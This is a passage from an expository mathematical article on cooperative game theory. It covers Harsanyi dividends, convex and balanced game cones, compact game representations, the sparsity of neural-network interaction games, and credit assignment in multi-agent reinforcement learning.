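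With five players, even a single player can receive less than they could earn alone. In another of Dehez's convex games, player 1 receives a tenth of each of four dividends of 1 and six dividends of −1. The total is −0.2, whereas player 1 could earn 0 alone.

Stronger restrictions on the shares do pick out the smaller sets. If every dividend is shared in proportion to the same list of weights, the result is a weighted Shapley value. For the Weber set, we can think of i's share of d(T) as the probability that i is the last member of T to arrive. Möbius inversion, starting from the larger coalitions, turns these shares into the probabilities that exactly the players in S are present just after i arrives. Dehez reports that Vasil'ev and Derks and colleagues proved that the payoffs are in the Weber set if none of these numbers is negative.

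### How many building blocks does a convex game need?

The positive games form a cone, which means that sums and positive multiples of positive games are also positive. The convex games form a cone too. A game in a cone generates an extreme ray if the only way to split it into two games from the cone is into multiples of itself. Adding non-negative multiples of these games gives all the other games in the cone.

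The cone of positive games has 2^n − 1 extreme rays, one for each unanimity game. A convex game stays convex when we add or subtract any additive game, so Studený and Kroupa (2014), in *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions*, subtract each player's solo earnings before looking for rays. To compare the two cones, we should also leave the n single-player unanimity games out of the count for positive games.

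| Players | Convexity conditions | Rays, positive games | Rays, convex games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 11 | 37 |
| 5 | 80 | 26 | 117,978 |
| 6 | 240 | 57 | unknown |

For three players, the additional ray is the game u_12 + u_13 + u_23 − u_123, in which each coalition is worth one less than its size. To prove that it is a ray, suppose it is the sum of two convex games with no solo earnings. For each pair ij, d(ij) + d(123) is 0 in the original game and non-negative in both parts, so it is 0 in both parts. Every pair's dividend in a part therefore equals that part's −d(123), so each part is a multiple of the original. If the van also earned player 2 an extra 1, the workshop's dividends for pairs would be 4, 2 and 1, and the game would be convex. Apart from solo earnings, it would be this ray plus 3u_12 + u_13.

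Shapley found the 37 rays for four players in 1971. Most later papers study submodular functions, which are convex games multiplied by −1, so the counts are the same. In *Attempting the impossible*, Csirmaz and Csirmaz (2024) computed 360 billion rays for six players and estimated that the total is between 1,000 and 10,000 times as large. They also showed that there are C(n, 2) · 2^(n−2) convexity conditions, none of them redundant. So few conditions can produce so many rays because each ray lies where many conditions hold with equality. With six players, at least 56 of the 240 conditions must hold with equality, and there are a huge number of ways to choose them.

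In *Many rays of the submodular cone*, Loho, Padrol and Poullot (2025) prove that, for large enough n, the number of rays is between 2^(2^(n−2)) and n^(2^n). The number of digits in the lower bound roughly doubles with each new player. *Extremality of tautological classes of matroids in nef cones* (2026) adds a large new family of rays built from matroids, which are abstract models of linear independence, but there is still no full description of the rays. We can check whether a given game is convex, but we cannot list the building blocks of convex games as we can list the unanimity games.

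### Balanced games and games with small teams

Balanced games form a larger cone than convex games, but they need far fewer building blocks. Take any division in the core and form the additive game with those payoffs. This game gives N its correct worth and every other coalition at least its worth, so we only have to lower some of the worths. With the Shapley value as the division, the workshop is

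v = (20/3)u_1 + (11/3)u_2 + (2/3)u_3 − (8/3)e_1 − (5/3)e_2 − (2/3)e_3 − (1/3)e_12 − (4/3)e_13 − (7/3)e_23,

where e_S is the game in which only S is worth 1. Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games*, show that the balanced games are exactly the non-negative combinations of the games u_i, −u_i and −e_S for S other than N. That makes 2^n + 2n − 2 building blocks, which is 12 for three players and 1,042 for ten. For this purpose, the games e_S are more convenient than the unanimity games. The difficulty has moved to the inequalities, because nobody has a general description of the smallest set of weights we need to check.

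The games whose Shapley value is in the core also form a cone. Apart from additive games, its rays correspond to the minimal balanced collections, which are the smallest sets of coalitions that can carry the Bondareva–Shapley weights. Three players have five of these: each player paired with the coalition of the other two, the three single players, and the three pairs. For the workshop, the amount subtracted above is

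(7/3)(e_1 + e_23) + (4/3)(e_2 + e_13) + (1/3)(e_3 + e_12) + (1/3)(e_1 + e_2 + e_3).

Each bracket is a game in which every player's Shapley value is 0, so subtracting it lowers the worths without changing the payoffs.

Convex games are also easier to handle when large coalitions have no dividends. A game is k-additive if every coalition of more than k players has dividend 0. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026), whose authors include Michel Grabisch and Hans Raj Tiwary, lists all the rays of the 3-additive convex games. Apart from solo earnings, they are the unanimity games for pairs and triples, and one game of the form u_ij + u_ik + u_jk − u_ijk for each triple. For ten players, there are 285 of these games.

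Testing a 3-additive game for convexity is also quick. For each pair of players i and j, the worst possible group of others consists of every k for whom d(ijk) is negative, so we add these negative dividends to d(ij) and check that the total is at least 0. With 30 players, this takes 435 checks, one for each pair, instead of about 117 billion.

The shortcut fails for 4-additive games because d(ijkl) can make the effect of including k depend on whether l is included. We then have to choose the worst group as a whole. Gallo and Simeone had already shown that testing these games for convexity is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* proves a similar result for every order of additivity from 4 upwards. We can show that such a game is not convex by naming one pair and one group for which the sum is negative. But some convex games of this kind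 have no short proof of convexity unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

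## How can a game with many players be described by few coefficients?

A general game with 30 players takes over a billion numbers to describe in any basis, so replacing worths by dividends does not shorten the description. To describe a large game briefly, we need to know something about its structure.

### Leaving out large coalitions

The simplest assumption is k-additivity: no coalition of more than k players has a nonzero dividend. The number of dividends to specify is then

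C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k).

For 30 players, the number of coefficients is 465 if k = 2 (30 single players and 435 pairs), 4,525 if k = 3 and 31,930 if k = 4.

The worths of single players and pairs determine all the other worths in a 2-additive game. Adding up the dividends inside S gives

v(S) = Σ v(ij) − (|S| − 2) · Σ v(i),

where the first sum runs over the pairs in S and the second over its members. For all three players in the workshop, the formula gives 18 − 6 = 12 instead of 11, because it ignores the dividend d(123) = −1. Small dividends can matter when there are many of them. If every triple among 30 players had a dividend of only −0.1, the formula would overstate the grand coalition's worth by 406, because there are 4,060 triples.

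*k*-additivity does not depend on whether we use unanimity games or Walsh functions. Once we allow a constant, both kinds of function for sets of at most *k* players generate the same games, because multiplying out the Walsh function of T gives only terms for subsets of T. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) relies on this fact.

### Games on a graph

In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) study games in which the players are the nodes of a graph and each edge has a weight. A coalition's worth is the total weight of the edges between its members. For example, the players could be cities that share the income from the highways connecting them. These games are 2-additive, a player alone earns nothing, and the weight of each edge is the dividend of the pair it connects.

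The Shapley value gives each city half the income of each of its highways, so computing it takes only a few hundred additions for 30 cities. The core is harder to compute. For a coalition S, the cut is the total weight of the edges between S and the other players, which equals v(N) minus what the two sides earn separately. If some cut is negative, the two sides earn more apart than together, so the core is empty. Otherwise, the Shapley value is in the core, because it gives every coalition its worth plus half its cut.

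Suppose that the highways from city 1 to cities 2 and 3 each earn 3, while the one between cities 2 and 3 loses 4. The three cities together earn 2, but cities 1 and 3 would earn 3 without city 2. The core is empty because the cut around city 2, which is the total value of its highways to the other cities, is −1. The Shapley value gives cities 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 3, −0.5 and −0.5, so city 2 gets 0.5 less than it would earn alone, and cities 1 and 3 together get 0.5 less than they would earn without city 2.

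A graph of 30 cities has 536,870,911 cuts. Deng and Papadimitriou prove that deciding whether a graph has a negative cut is NP-complete. A game can therefore have a short description and an easily computed Shapley value even when basic questions about its core are hard to answer.

If no weight is negative, the game is positive, so its core consists of all the ways to split each highway's income between its two cities. Deng and Papadimitriou use this to test quickly whether a proposed division is in the core, by solving a flow problem in which money flows from each highway to the cities at its ends. Tiwary and co-authors extend the idea to k-additive games in which only single players can have negative dividends. They use a linear program whose size grows like n^k to test a proposed division or to find the core division that is best for a particular player.

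The cut test does not extend to games with dividends for triples. In the three-voter majority game, all three voters together earn 1, and no split into two groups earns more in total. No cut is therefore negative, but the core is empty.

### Rules about who is absent

In *Marginal Contribution Nets* (2005), Ieong and Shoham proposed describing a game by a list of rules, each with a pattern and a value. A coalition's worth is the sum of the values of the rules whose patterns it fits. If the patterns only require certain players to be present, each rule is a multiple of a unanimity game and its value is a dividend. Ieong and Shoham also allow patterns that require players to be absent.

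In the workshop, the van adds 2 to what player 1 earns without player 2, but only 1 when player 2 is there. In dividends, this is 2u_13 − u_123. We can replace these two terms by two rules with positive values:

- If players 1 and 3 are present, add 1.
- If players 1 and 3 are present and player 2 is absent, add another 1.

The second rule is the game u_13 − u_123. In general, let P be the set of players that a rule requires to be present and Q the set that it requires to be absent. A rule with value c is then the game

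c · Σ_{R ⊆ Q} (−1)^|R| u_{P ∪ R}.

If Q has q members, one rule expands into 2^q dividends. A rule that requires ten players to be absent takes 1,024 of them.

The Shapley value remains easy to compute because we can treat each rule separately and add the results. Suppose a rule requires p players to be present and q to be absent. A required player makes the rule apply if it arrives after all the other required players and before all the excluded ones, which happens in a fraction (p − 1)! q!/(p + q)! of all arrival orders. An excluded player cancels the rule if it arrives after all the required players and before the other excluded ones, which happens in a fraction p! (q − 1)!/(p + q)! of the orders.

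The second rule above gives 1/6 each to players 1 and 3 and −1/3 to player 2. The remaining rules are 4 for player 1, 2 for player 2, 4 for the pair {1, 2} and 1 for the pair {1, 3}. Player 2's total is therefore 2 + 2 − 1/3 = 11/3, as before.

Ieong and Shoham's main example of how rules can shorten a description is the unit game, in which every non-empty coalition is worth 1. Every non-empty coalition has a dividend of 1 or −1, so a 30-player unit game has over a billion non-zero dividends. The same game can be described with only 30 rules, each adding 1 when its condition holds: player 1 is present, player 2 is present without player 1, player 3 is present without players 1 and 2, and so on. However, the unit game is a single term in the dual basis, so rules are not always the shortest description.

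Rules do not form a basis either. A pattern can require each player to be present, require them to be absent, or not mention them, so there are far more patterns than dimensions. The same game therefore has many lists of rules, and the two lists for the workshop each contain five rules. We can always use the dividends as a list of rules, but finding a much shorter list may require insight into where the game came from.

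Questions about the core remain hard for games described by rules, since these include the games on graphs. Ieong and Shoham give an algorithm for these questions that builds a graph, joining two players by an edge if both appear in some rule. Its running time grows exponentially only with the graph's treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. If 30 players stand in a line and each rule involves only two neighbours, the treewidth is 1 and the algorithm is fast.

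### Listing only the gains from joining

Ieong and Shoham compare their rules with an earlier scheme by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm for superadditive games. The scheme lists a coalition's worth only if it is more than the members could earn by splitting up. Any other coalition's worth is the highest total its members could earn by splitting up.

For the workshop, the list leaves out the coalition of players 2 and 3, who earn 2 whether they work together or separately. It includes the grand coalition despite its negative dividend, because the grand coalition earns 11 and the best split earns 10.

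The length of such a list depends heavily on whether players can work on several projects at once. Suppose player 1 can earn 1 from a project with each of 29 partners. If player 1 can work with all of them at once, the game has 29 nonzero dividends, but the synergy list must include every coalition of player 1 and at least one partner, because splitting off any partner loses 1. If player 1 can work with only one partner at a time, like the owner of a single left glove, the synergy list needs just the 29 pairs, but the dividends must correct for all the projects that cannot take place together.

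| Player 1 can work with | Nonzero dividends | Synergy list | Rules with absent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 29 partners at once | 29 | 536,870,911 | 29 |
| one partner at a time | 536,870,911 | 29 | 29 |

For the game in the second row, each rule gives a value of 1 to coalitions that contain player 1 and a given partner but none of the earlier partners.

A synergy list can represent some games with substitutes, such as the one in the second row, where the partners are perfect substitutes. It cannot represent the unit game, where two separate coalitions lose value by merging. Ieong and Shoham's claim that a synergy list cannot represent games with substitutes is therefore too broad.

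A synergy list also makes worths hard to find, because the best way to split a large coalition may be difficult to identify. Ieong and Shoham report that finding even one coalition's worth is NP-complete. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) uses, as a criterion for classifying compact descriptions, whether we can compute any given coalition's worth from the description in polynomial time. Lists of dividends and rules meet this condition, since we only have to add the terms that apply.

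Conitzer and Sandholm later proposed splitting a game into separate issues and listing every coalition's worth for each one. If there are a hundred issues with five players each, this takes at most 3,100 worths, however many players the game has.

### A short formula with no zero dividends

Some games have a short description although none of their dividends is zero. In a product game, each player i has a number a_i, and

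v(S) = Π_{i ∈ S} a_i − 1.

The −1 makes the empty coalition worth 0. To find the dividends, we write each a_i as 1 + (a_i − 1) and multiply out the product. Each term comes from choosing a_i − 1 for the players in some coalition T and 1 for the others. The term for the empty coalition is 1, which cancels the −1, so

d(T) = Π_{i ∈ T} (a_i − 1).

*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) uses an example from Pierre Dehez in which the three players have the numbers a_i = 2, 4 and 6. The dividends are 1, 3 and 5 for the single players, 3, 5 and 15 for the pairs, and 15 for all three players together. They add up to 2 · 4 · 6 − 1 = 47, and the Shapley values are 10, 17 and 20. With 30 players, 30 numbers replace more than a billion dividends, all of which are nonzero if no a_i equals 1.

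We do not need the dividends to find the Shapley values. The multilinear extension is also a product, so player i's value is a_i − 1 times the average of

Π_{j ≠ i} (1 + (a_j − 1)t)

as t goes from 0 to 1. For player 1 in the example, this is the average of (1 + 3t)(1 + 5t), which is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The number of steps needed for all the players grows only with the square of their number.

Tensor networks extend this idea to games that are not exact products. Instead of one number, each player has a small array of numbers, and the arrays of linked players share indices over which we sum. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses tensor networks to explain neural networks' predictions about molecules. It links the arrays as the nodes are linked in the molecule's graph and fits them to a sample of worths. With as few as 50 evaluations of the neural network, the resulting Shapley values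 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones, where 1 means that two lists are proportional. The method best suits games in which distant nodes affect each other mainly through the nodes between them.

### How many dividends do trained networks need?

Whether real games are sparse in the unanimity basis is an empirical question. The largest body of evidence comes from neural networks, where the players are parts of one input and a coalition's worth is the network's output when only the coalition's parts are visible.

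Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested networks on 1,000 images, 100 sentences and 100 three-dimensional point clouds of motorbikes. Each game had ten players, or nine for the motorbikes, which was few enough to compute the output for every coalition. They hid a part of an image by replacing that part's features in an early layer of the network with fixed baseline values. They hid a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it, with a baseline embedding, and hid a motorbike part by moving its points to the centre of the shape. A coalition's worth was the log odds that the network gave to the correct category or, for language models, to the predicted next word.

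They then described each game as a sum of unanimity games u_T, called AND interactions, and dual games m_T, called OR interactions. They chose the sum with the smallest total of absolute coefficients among those that matched every output within a tolerance. The tolerance was 2% of the average difference between the output for the full input and the output with everything hidden. They counted an interaction as salient if its coefficient exceeded this tolerance.

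The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks, out of 2,048 possible interactions (1,024 for the motorbikes). Zhang and colleagues also approximated the network's output for every coalition using only the 100 largest interactions and a constant, which accounted for 99.7% of the variance.

The result reveals structure in the outputs because, although the fitting method favours short descriptions, it could not have found one for an arbitrary table of 1,024 outputs. But the result covers only a few selected players. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided the features into 25 blocks, chose the ten with the strongest activations and left the others visible throughout. For text, they chose meaningful phrases by hand. A game among all the words of a long document might not have such a short description.

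They also tested whether the same interactions recur. For a network that detects eyeglasses, the 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones in a typical face. For the motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%. Since a list of 100 can include all the single parts and all the pairs of both kinds, part of this overlap may only reflect how common small interactions are.

### Can we prove that a network's game is sparse?

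*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gave an early proof that the dividends of networks are sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) restates its three conditions: very large coalitions have no dividends, the average output rises as more parts become visible, and the output stays fairly stable when parts are hidden. Much of the sparsity result depends on the first condition, which assumes that the game is k-additive for some k below n.

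Zhang and colleagues replace these conditions with two others, that the average output of coalitions of each size rises with size and that it rises smoothly. But dividends that cancel do not show up in these averages. In the tennis example, subtracting the game with good teams {1, 3} and {2, 4} from the one with good teams {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives an average worth of 0 for every size of coalition, although four dividends are not zero.

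The bound on the number of salient interactions depends on how much positive and negative interactions cancel. Zhang and colleagues measure this cancellation instead of deriving it, using a coefficient that is 1 if nothing cancels and 0 if everything does. The bound is inversely proportional to this coefficient, which averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, so the bound was typically a few times larger than it would be without cancellation. The argument explains why sparsity is common in these networks, but it does not guarantee sparsity for every network that meets the two conditions.

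Outside neural networks, *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) reports a measured game that is far from sparse. Its players are eight sources of data for a search for new materials, and ten repeated runs give an estimate of the noise.

| Coalition size | Coalitions | Sum of dividends | Sum of absolute dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 28 | −0.03 | 0.74 |
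| 3 | 56 | −2.17 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 70 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| 5 | 56 | −7.70 | 7.84 |
| 6 | 28 | 5.17 | 5.17 |

The individual dividends of large coalitions are too noisy to interpret here, as expected, because errors grow with coalition size. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the 95% intervals for the summed dividends at sizes 4 to 7 exclude zero. Dividends can also alternate in sign with coalition size in games whose values are known exactly, such as the five-voter majority game. In the game studied here, keeping only the dividends of single players and pairs would discard most of the dividends' total absolute value.

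### Sparsity depends on the baseline and the basis

Heidari and Rabusseau point out that the baseline used to represent a hidden part is a modelling choice. This choice can determine whether the game for a given model and input is sparse. Suppose a model multiplies ten inputs, each equal to 2. If hiding an input sets it to 0, the output is 0 unless all ten are visible, so the game has only one nonzero dividend, 1,024. If hiding an input sets it to 1, and we subtract the output with everything hidden, the worth of a coalition S is 2^|S| − 1. This is a product game in which all 1,023 dividends equal 1.

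*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that OR interactions become AND interactions if we swap the hidden and visible states. Allowing both kinds therefore lets us choose which state counts as absence for each term, which shortens the description. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), the optimised AND and OR interactions were sparser than the original Harsanyi dividends of the same networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their interactions are only one way to represent what a network computes.

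A game can also be sparse in the Fourier (or Walsh) basis without having few dividends. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of their full fit for a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task. To convert such coefficients F(S) into dividends, *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the formula

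d(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ_{S ⊇ T} F(S).

One Fourier term contributes a dividend to every nonempty subset of its coalition, plus a constant. If the coalition has three players, a coefficient of 1 becomes a dividend of −2 for each player, 4 for each pair and −8 for all three. If it has ten players, the largest dividend is 1,024, so an error of 0.01 in the coefficient becomes an error of about 10 in that dividend.

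### Finding the dividends without measuring every worth

If we know that a game is sparse but not which dividends are nonzero, we can try to find them from a small number of worths. *Learning to Understand* (2024) gives an algorithm for a game with K nonzero dividends in random positions. It needs a number of worths proportional to K · n. In tests on real functions with about 20 inputs, a few thousand of the roughly one million possible dividends were enough for a close match.

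*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* removes the assumption of random positions by choosing each coalition based on earlier results. Suppose a game with eight players has a single nonzero dividend, 5 for the coalition {3, 7}. The grand coalition's worth is 5. Without players 1 to 4, the worth is 0, so the dividend involves at least one of them. Without players 1 and 2, the worth is still 5, so the dividend involves neither of them. More measurements like these identify players 3 and 7. When there are several dividends, the method groups them by whether they involve the removed players, discards groups whose total is 0, and subtracts each dividend it finds from later measurements.

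If a game with n players has s nonzero dividends, all belonging to coalitions of at most d players, the number of worths needed to find them grows like s · d · log(n/d). With 1,000 players, 100 nonzero dividends and coalitions of at most five players, this expression is about 3,800 with base-2 logarithms, although the actual count also includes a constant factor. There are more than 8 trillion coalitions of at most five players. The paper proves that no deterministic method can improve on this growth by more than a factor of about log s. A second version of the method needs roughly d times as many worths but can measure many of them in parallel.

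Both versions assume that the measurements are exact and that dividends in a group never cancel. Random dividends almost never cancel exactly, but the dividends of substitute players often do. In the glove game u_13 + u_23 − u_123, the grand coalition and the coalition without player 2 are both worth 1, so the dividends involving player 2 add up to 0. A search that started by removing player 2 would discard these dividends and return u_13, which leaves out player 2's right glove.

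Butler and colleagues work with noisy outputs and estimate Fourier coefficients instead. An earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 runs of a language model to find interactions of up to five parts in an input with 100 parts. Their method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate explanations. It fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs, then calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. This works because when several parts of an input interact in these models, smaller groups of those parts usually interact too, and decision trees find this pattern easily. In two test tasks, when Butler and colleagues removed one member from a coalition with a large coefficient, the remaining coalition also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. A project that needs all five of its members has this property in the Fourier basis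 but not in the unanimity basis, where only the full group of five has a nonzero coefficient.

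## What does the decomposition say about the value functions of learning agents?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the cooperative multi-agent version, several agents, such as robots in a warehouse, act at the same time and receive one shared reward. At each step the environment is in a state s, and each agent i chooses an action a_i. Together these choices form the joint action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The joint value function Q(s, a) is the total reward the team can expect if it takes joint action a in state s and then follows a given policy. In this total, each reward is usually multiplied by a factor γ < 1 for each step of delay.

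All the agents receive the same reward, so an agent cannot tell from it whether its own action helped. Working out how much each agent contributed is the credit assignment problem, and it resembles dividing the workshop's 11 among three players. But Q assigns a number to each joint action rather than to each coalition, so we first have to turn it into a game.

### What does an absent agent do?

An agent cannot be missing from a joint action, so we have to decide what it does when it is outside the coalition. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives each agent a default action. For a fixed state and joint action a, the worth of a coalition S is

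v(S) = Q(members of S act as in a, all others take their default) − Q(everyone takes their default).

The subtraction makes v(∅) = 0. Suppose three robots can each work or idle. The team's value is 20 if they all idle, and 20 plus the workshop's worth of S if exactly the robots in S work. If idling is the default and a is the joint action in which all three work, the subtraction cancels the 20 and we get the workshop game, with its dividends of 4, 2, 0, 4, 2, 0 and −1.

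A different default can give quite different dividends. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation*, describe two robot arms that must lift an object together. They earn a reward if both lift, pay a penalty if only one does, and get 0 if both stay still. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, the joint action in which both lift has these dividends:

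| Default for an absent arm | d(1) | d(2) | d(12) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | −2 | −2 | 14 | 10 |
| Lift with probability 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Lift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lifting alone is harmful compared with two idle arms but helpful compared with two random ones. If lifting is the default, there is no difference to explain. The dividends therefore depend on both the joint action and the default. The default can also be a whole policy. In *MACIE* (2025), coalition members follow their learned policies while the others follow a baseline policy.

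### Which interactions can a network represent?

If each agent has two actions and one of them is the default, the value function in a given state is a constant plus a game whose coalitions are the sets of agents that take the other action. We can then sort learning methods by the order of the interactions they allow, which is the size of the largest coalition that can have a nonzero dividend.

Value-decomposition networks, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2018, represent Q as a sum of terms Q_i(s, a_i), one for each agent, so Q has only single-agent dividends and a constant. This restriction lets the agents maximise the sum without communicating, because each agent only has to maximise its own term. Garrido-Merchán calls this property Individual-Global-Max, the usual name in the field.

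Coordination graphs add terms for pairs of agents. In *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the formula is

Q(s, a) = Σ_i Q_i(s, a_i) + Σ_{ij} Q_ij(s, a_i, a_j),

where the second sum runs over the edges of a graph. The terms are not unique, since we can move a single-agent term into one of that agent's pair terms. Dividends remove this freedom by requiring each term to be 0 whenever one of its agents takes its default action. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) uses neural networks for the pair terms. The agents can no longer maximise separately, so they pass messages along the edges to look for the best joint action.

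*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that no collection of pair terms can represent every joint value function. This also follows from the uniqueness of the dividend expansion, since u_123 has a dividend of 1 for three agents and so cannot equal a sum of pair terms. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) gives an example with four agents whose reward depends only on how many of them choose action B, so there are five possible rewards, one for each count from 0 to 4. By symmetry, a pairwise model has only one constant, one single-agent dividend and one pair dividend to adjust, so it cannot match five arbitrary numbers.

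The graph can also include larger groups, but they require a lot of computation. According to *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), moving from pairs to triples raises the number of action combinations per group from the square to the cube of the number of actions. With six actions, that is 216 combinations instead of 36.

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, works differently. It feeds the single-agent terms into a mixing function,

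Q(s, a) = f_s(Q_1, …, Q_n),

which must never fall when one of the Q_i rises. Each agent can still maximise its own term. *Learning to Represent Action Values as a Hypergraph on the Action Vertices* (2020) classes such methods as single-agent models with a mixing function on top, which is accurate for what goes into the function but not for what comes out.

For example, let Q_i be 1 if robot i works and 0 if it idles, and let f be the workshop's multilinear extension plus 20. This function never falls when an input rises from 0 towards 1, because no robot lowers the workshop's worth by joining. It reproduces all eight values, including the effect of the three-robot dividend. The same construction works for every monotone game, of any order. But monotone mixing cannot represent the two lifting arms, because an arm that lifts lowers the value if the other stays still and raises it if the other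 lifts too.

| Joint value, apart from a constant | Value-decomposition network | Graph with all pairs | Monotone mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo earnings only, 4u_1 + 2u_2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Workshop | no | no | yes |
| Ten robots all needed | no | no | yes |
| Two lifting arms | no | yes | no |

Monotone mixing therefore restricts the signs of marginal contributions, and coordination graphs restrict the order.

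### More than two actions

With m actions per agent, there is a separate game for each joint action, but these games share many dividends. The dividend of a coalition T depends only on the actions of T's members, because the formula sets everyone else to their default. It is 0 if any member takes its default. To list the coefficients of order k, we choose k of the n agents and one of the m − 1 other actions for each, which gives

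C(n, k) · (m − 1)^k

coefficients. By the binomial theorem, the total over all k is m^n, the number of joint actions. So the dividends again rearrange the information without shortening it. Eight agents with six actions each have these coefficients:

| Order | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone takes the default) | 1 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 700 |
| 3 | 7,000 |
| 4 to 8 | 1,671,875 |

Liu and colleagues also write the team's reward as a sum of terms of every order, and conclude that there are too many terms to learn. Their method keeps only interactions between an agent and the agents it can see. This limits which agents can interact, but still allows high-order terms when many agents are close together.

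### How wrong is an additive network?

Suppose two agents each choose whether to act. The pair's dividend d is the value when both act, minus the two values when only one acts, plus the value when neither acts. A value-decomposition network adds one value per agent, so its estimates always have a pair dividend of 0. Combining its four errors (true value minus estimate) with the same signs therefore gives d, so at least one error has size |d|/4 or more.

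If the training data contain all four joint actions equally often, the best least-squares fit has an error of size |d|/4 at every joint action. This is because the fit drops only the χ_12 term of the Walsh expansion, which has coefficient d/4, and χ_12 is always 1 or −1.

Garrido-Merchán's example has the values 8, −12, −12 and 0. The dividend is 8 + 12 + 12 + 0 = 32, so the error should be 8.

| Joint action | True value | Best additive fit | Error |
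|---|---|---|---|
| Both take action A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Only agent 1 takes A | −12 | −4 | −8 |
| Only agent 2 takes A | −12 | −4 | −8 |
| Neither takes A | 0 | −8 | 8 |

Garrido-Merchán notes that no amount of data can correct this error. But the best joint action still has the highest fitted value, so the agents would choose correctly even though all four values are wrong.

The errors change with the mix of data. If each agent independently takes action A with probability p, the errors are d(1 − p)² when both take it, −dp(1 − p) when one does, and dp² when neither does. With d = 32 and p = 0.9, they are 0.32, −2.88 and 25.92. An additive network can therefore become accurate for the joint actions that the agents usually take and very inaccurate for those they now rarely take.

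This can also work against the agents. Liu and colleagues calculate when independent learners give up on lifting. Let R be the reward, P the penalty, and p the probability that the other arm does not lift. Lifting then earns (1 − p)R − pP on average, and staying still earns −(1 − p)P. Staying still looks better when

R/P < (2p − 1)/(1 − p).

Suppose each arm has six actions, only one of which lifts, and tries them all equally often. Then p = 5/6 and the right side is 4. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 2, the ratio is 5, so lifting looks better. If the penalty rises to 3, the ratio falls to about 3.3, and both arms learn to stay still even though lifting together would earn 10.

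With more agents, uniform data lead an additive network to slopes equal to the Banzhaf values, as in the Walsh fit.

### When do dividends add up across rewards?

Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as one for deliveries and one for saving energy. If the dividends were linear in the reward, we could compute them separately for each part and add the results.

This works if the policies are fixed, because the team's probability of reaching each state and taking each joint action at each step then doesn't depend on the reward. The value is a sum of rewards weighted by these probabilities and by powers of γ, so it is linear in the reward. Each coalition's worth is a difference between two such values, and each dividend is a signed sum of worths, so both are also linear in the reward.

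Dividends can fail to add across rewards if each coalition follows the policy that is best for the reward in question. Suppose a single agent acts once and can go left, go right or wait. Waiting is the default and earns nothing. One reward gives 1 for left and 0 for right, and another gives 0 for left and 1 for right. The agent's best value is 1 under either reward, so its dividend is 1 in both cases. Under the sum of the two rewards, left and right each earn 1, but the agent can choose only one of them, so its dividend is 1, not 2.

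This is Luce and Raiffa's objection to additivity, and it applies when the agents retrain. If a designer changes the weight on energy, the new dividends can be calculated as long as the trained agents stay as they are, but someone has to measure the dividends again if the agents retrain.

### Credit that adds up and credit that gives the right incentive

The difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer described in 2001, gives each agent the team's value minus what that value would have been if the agent had taken its default action. Garrido-Merchán shows that this is the agent's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others, which is one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. COMA, a 2018 method by Foerster and colleagues, instead subtracts the average value over the actions the agent might have taken.

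The difference rewards for the three robots are 9, 5 and 1. They add up to 15, although the team gains only 11, because each member of a coalition receives the coalition's whole dividend. Garrido-Merchán describes such an excess as the general pattern, but it depends on the signs of the dividends. If a task needs any two of three agents and all three take part, removing any one of them would not change the result, so all the difference rewards are 0 and no agent gets credit for a success.

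Shapley credits always add up to the team's gain, but difference rewards have an advantage in training. The amount they subtract doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so they rank the agent's actions in the same order as the team's value does. Shapley credits can give the wrong ranking. Suppose the team's value is −12 when only agent 1 acts, 0 when only agent 2 acts, and 2 when both act. When agent 2 acts, agent 1 should act too, since this raises the team's value from 0 to 2. But agent 1's Shapley credit is (−12 + 2)/2 = −5 for acting and 0 for taking its default action, so it would choose the default action if it maximised this credit.

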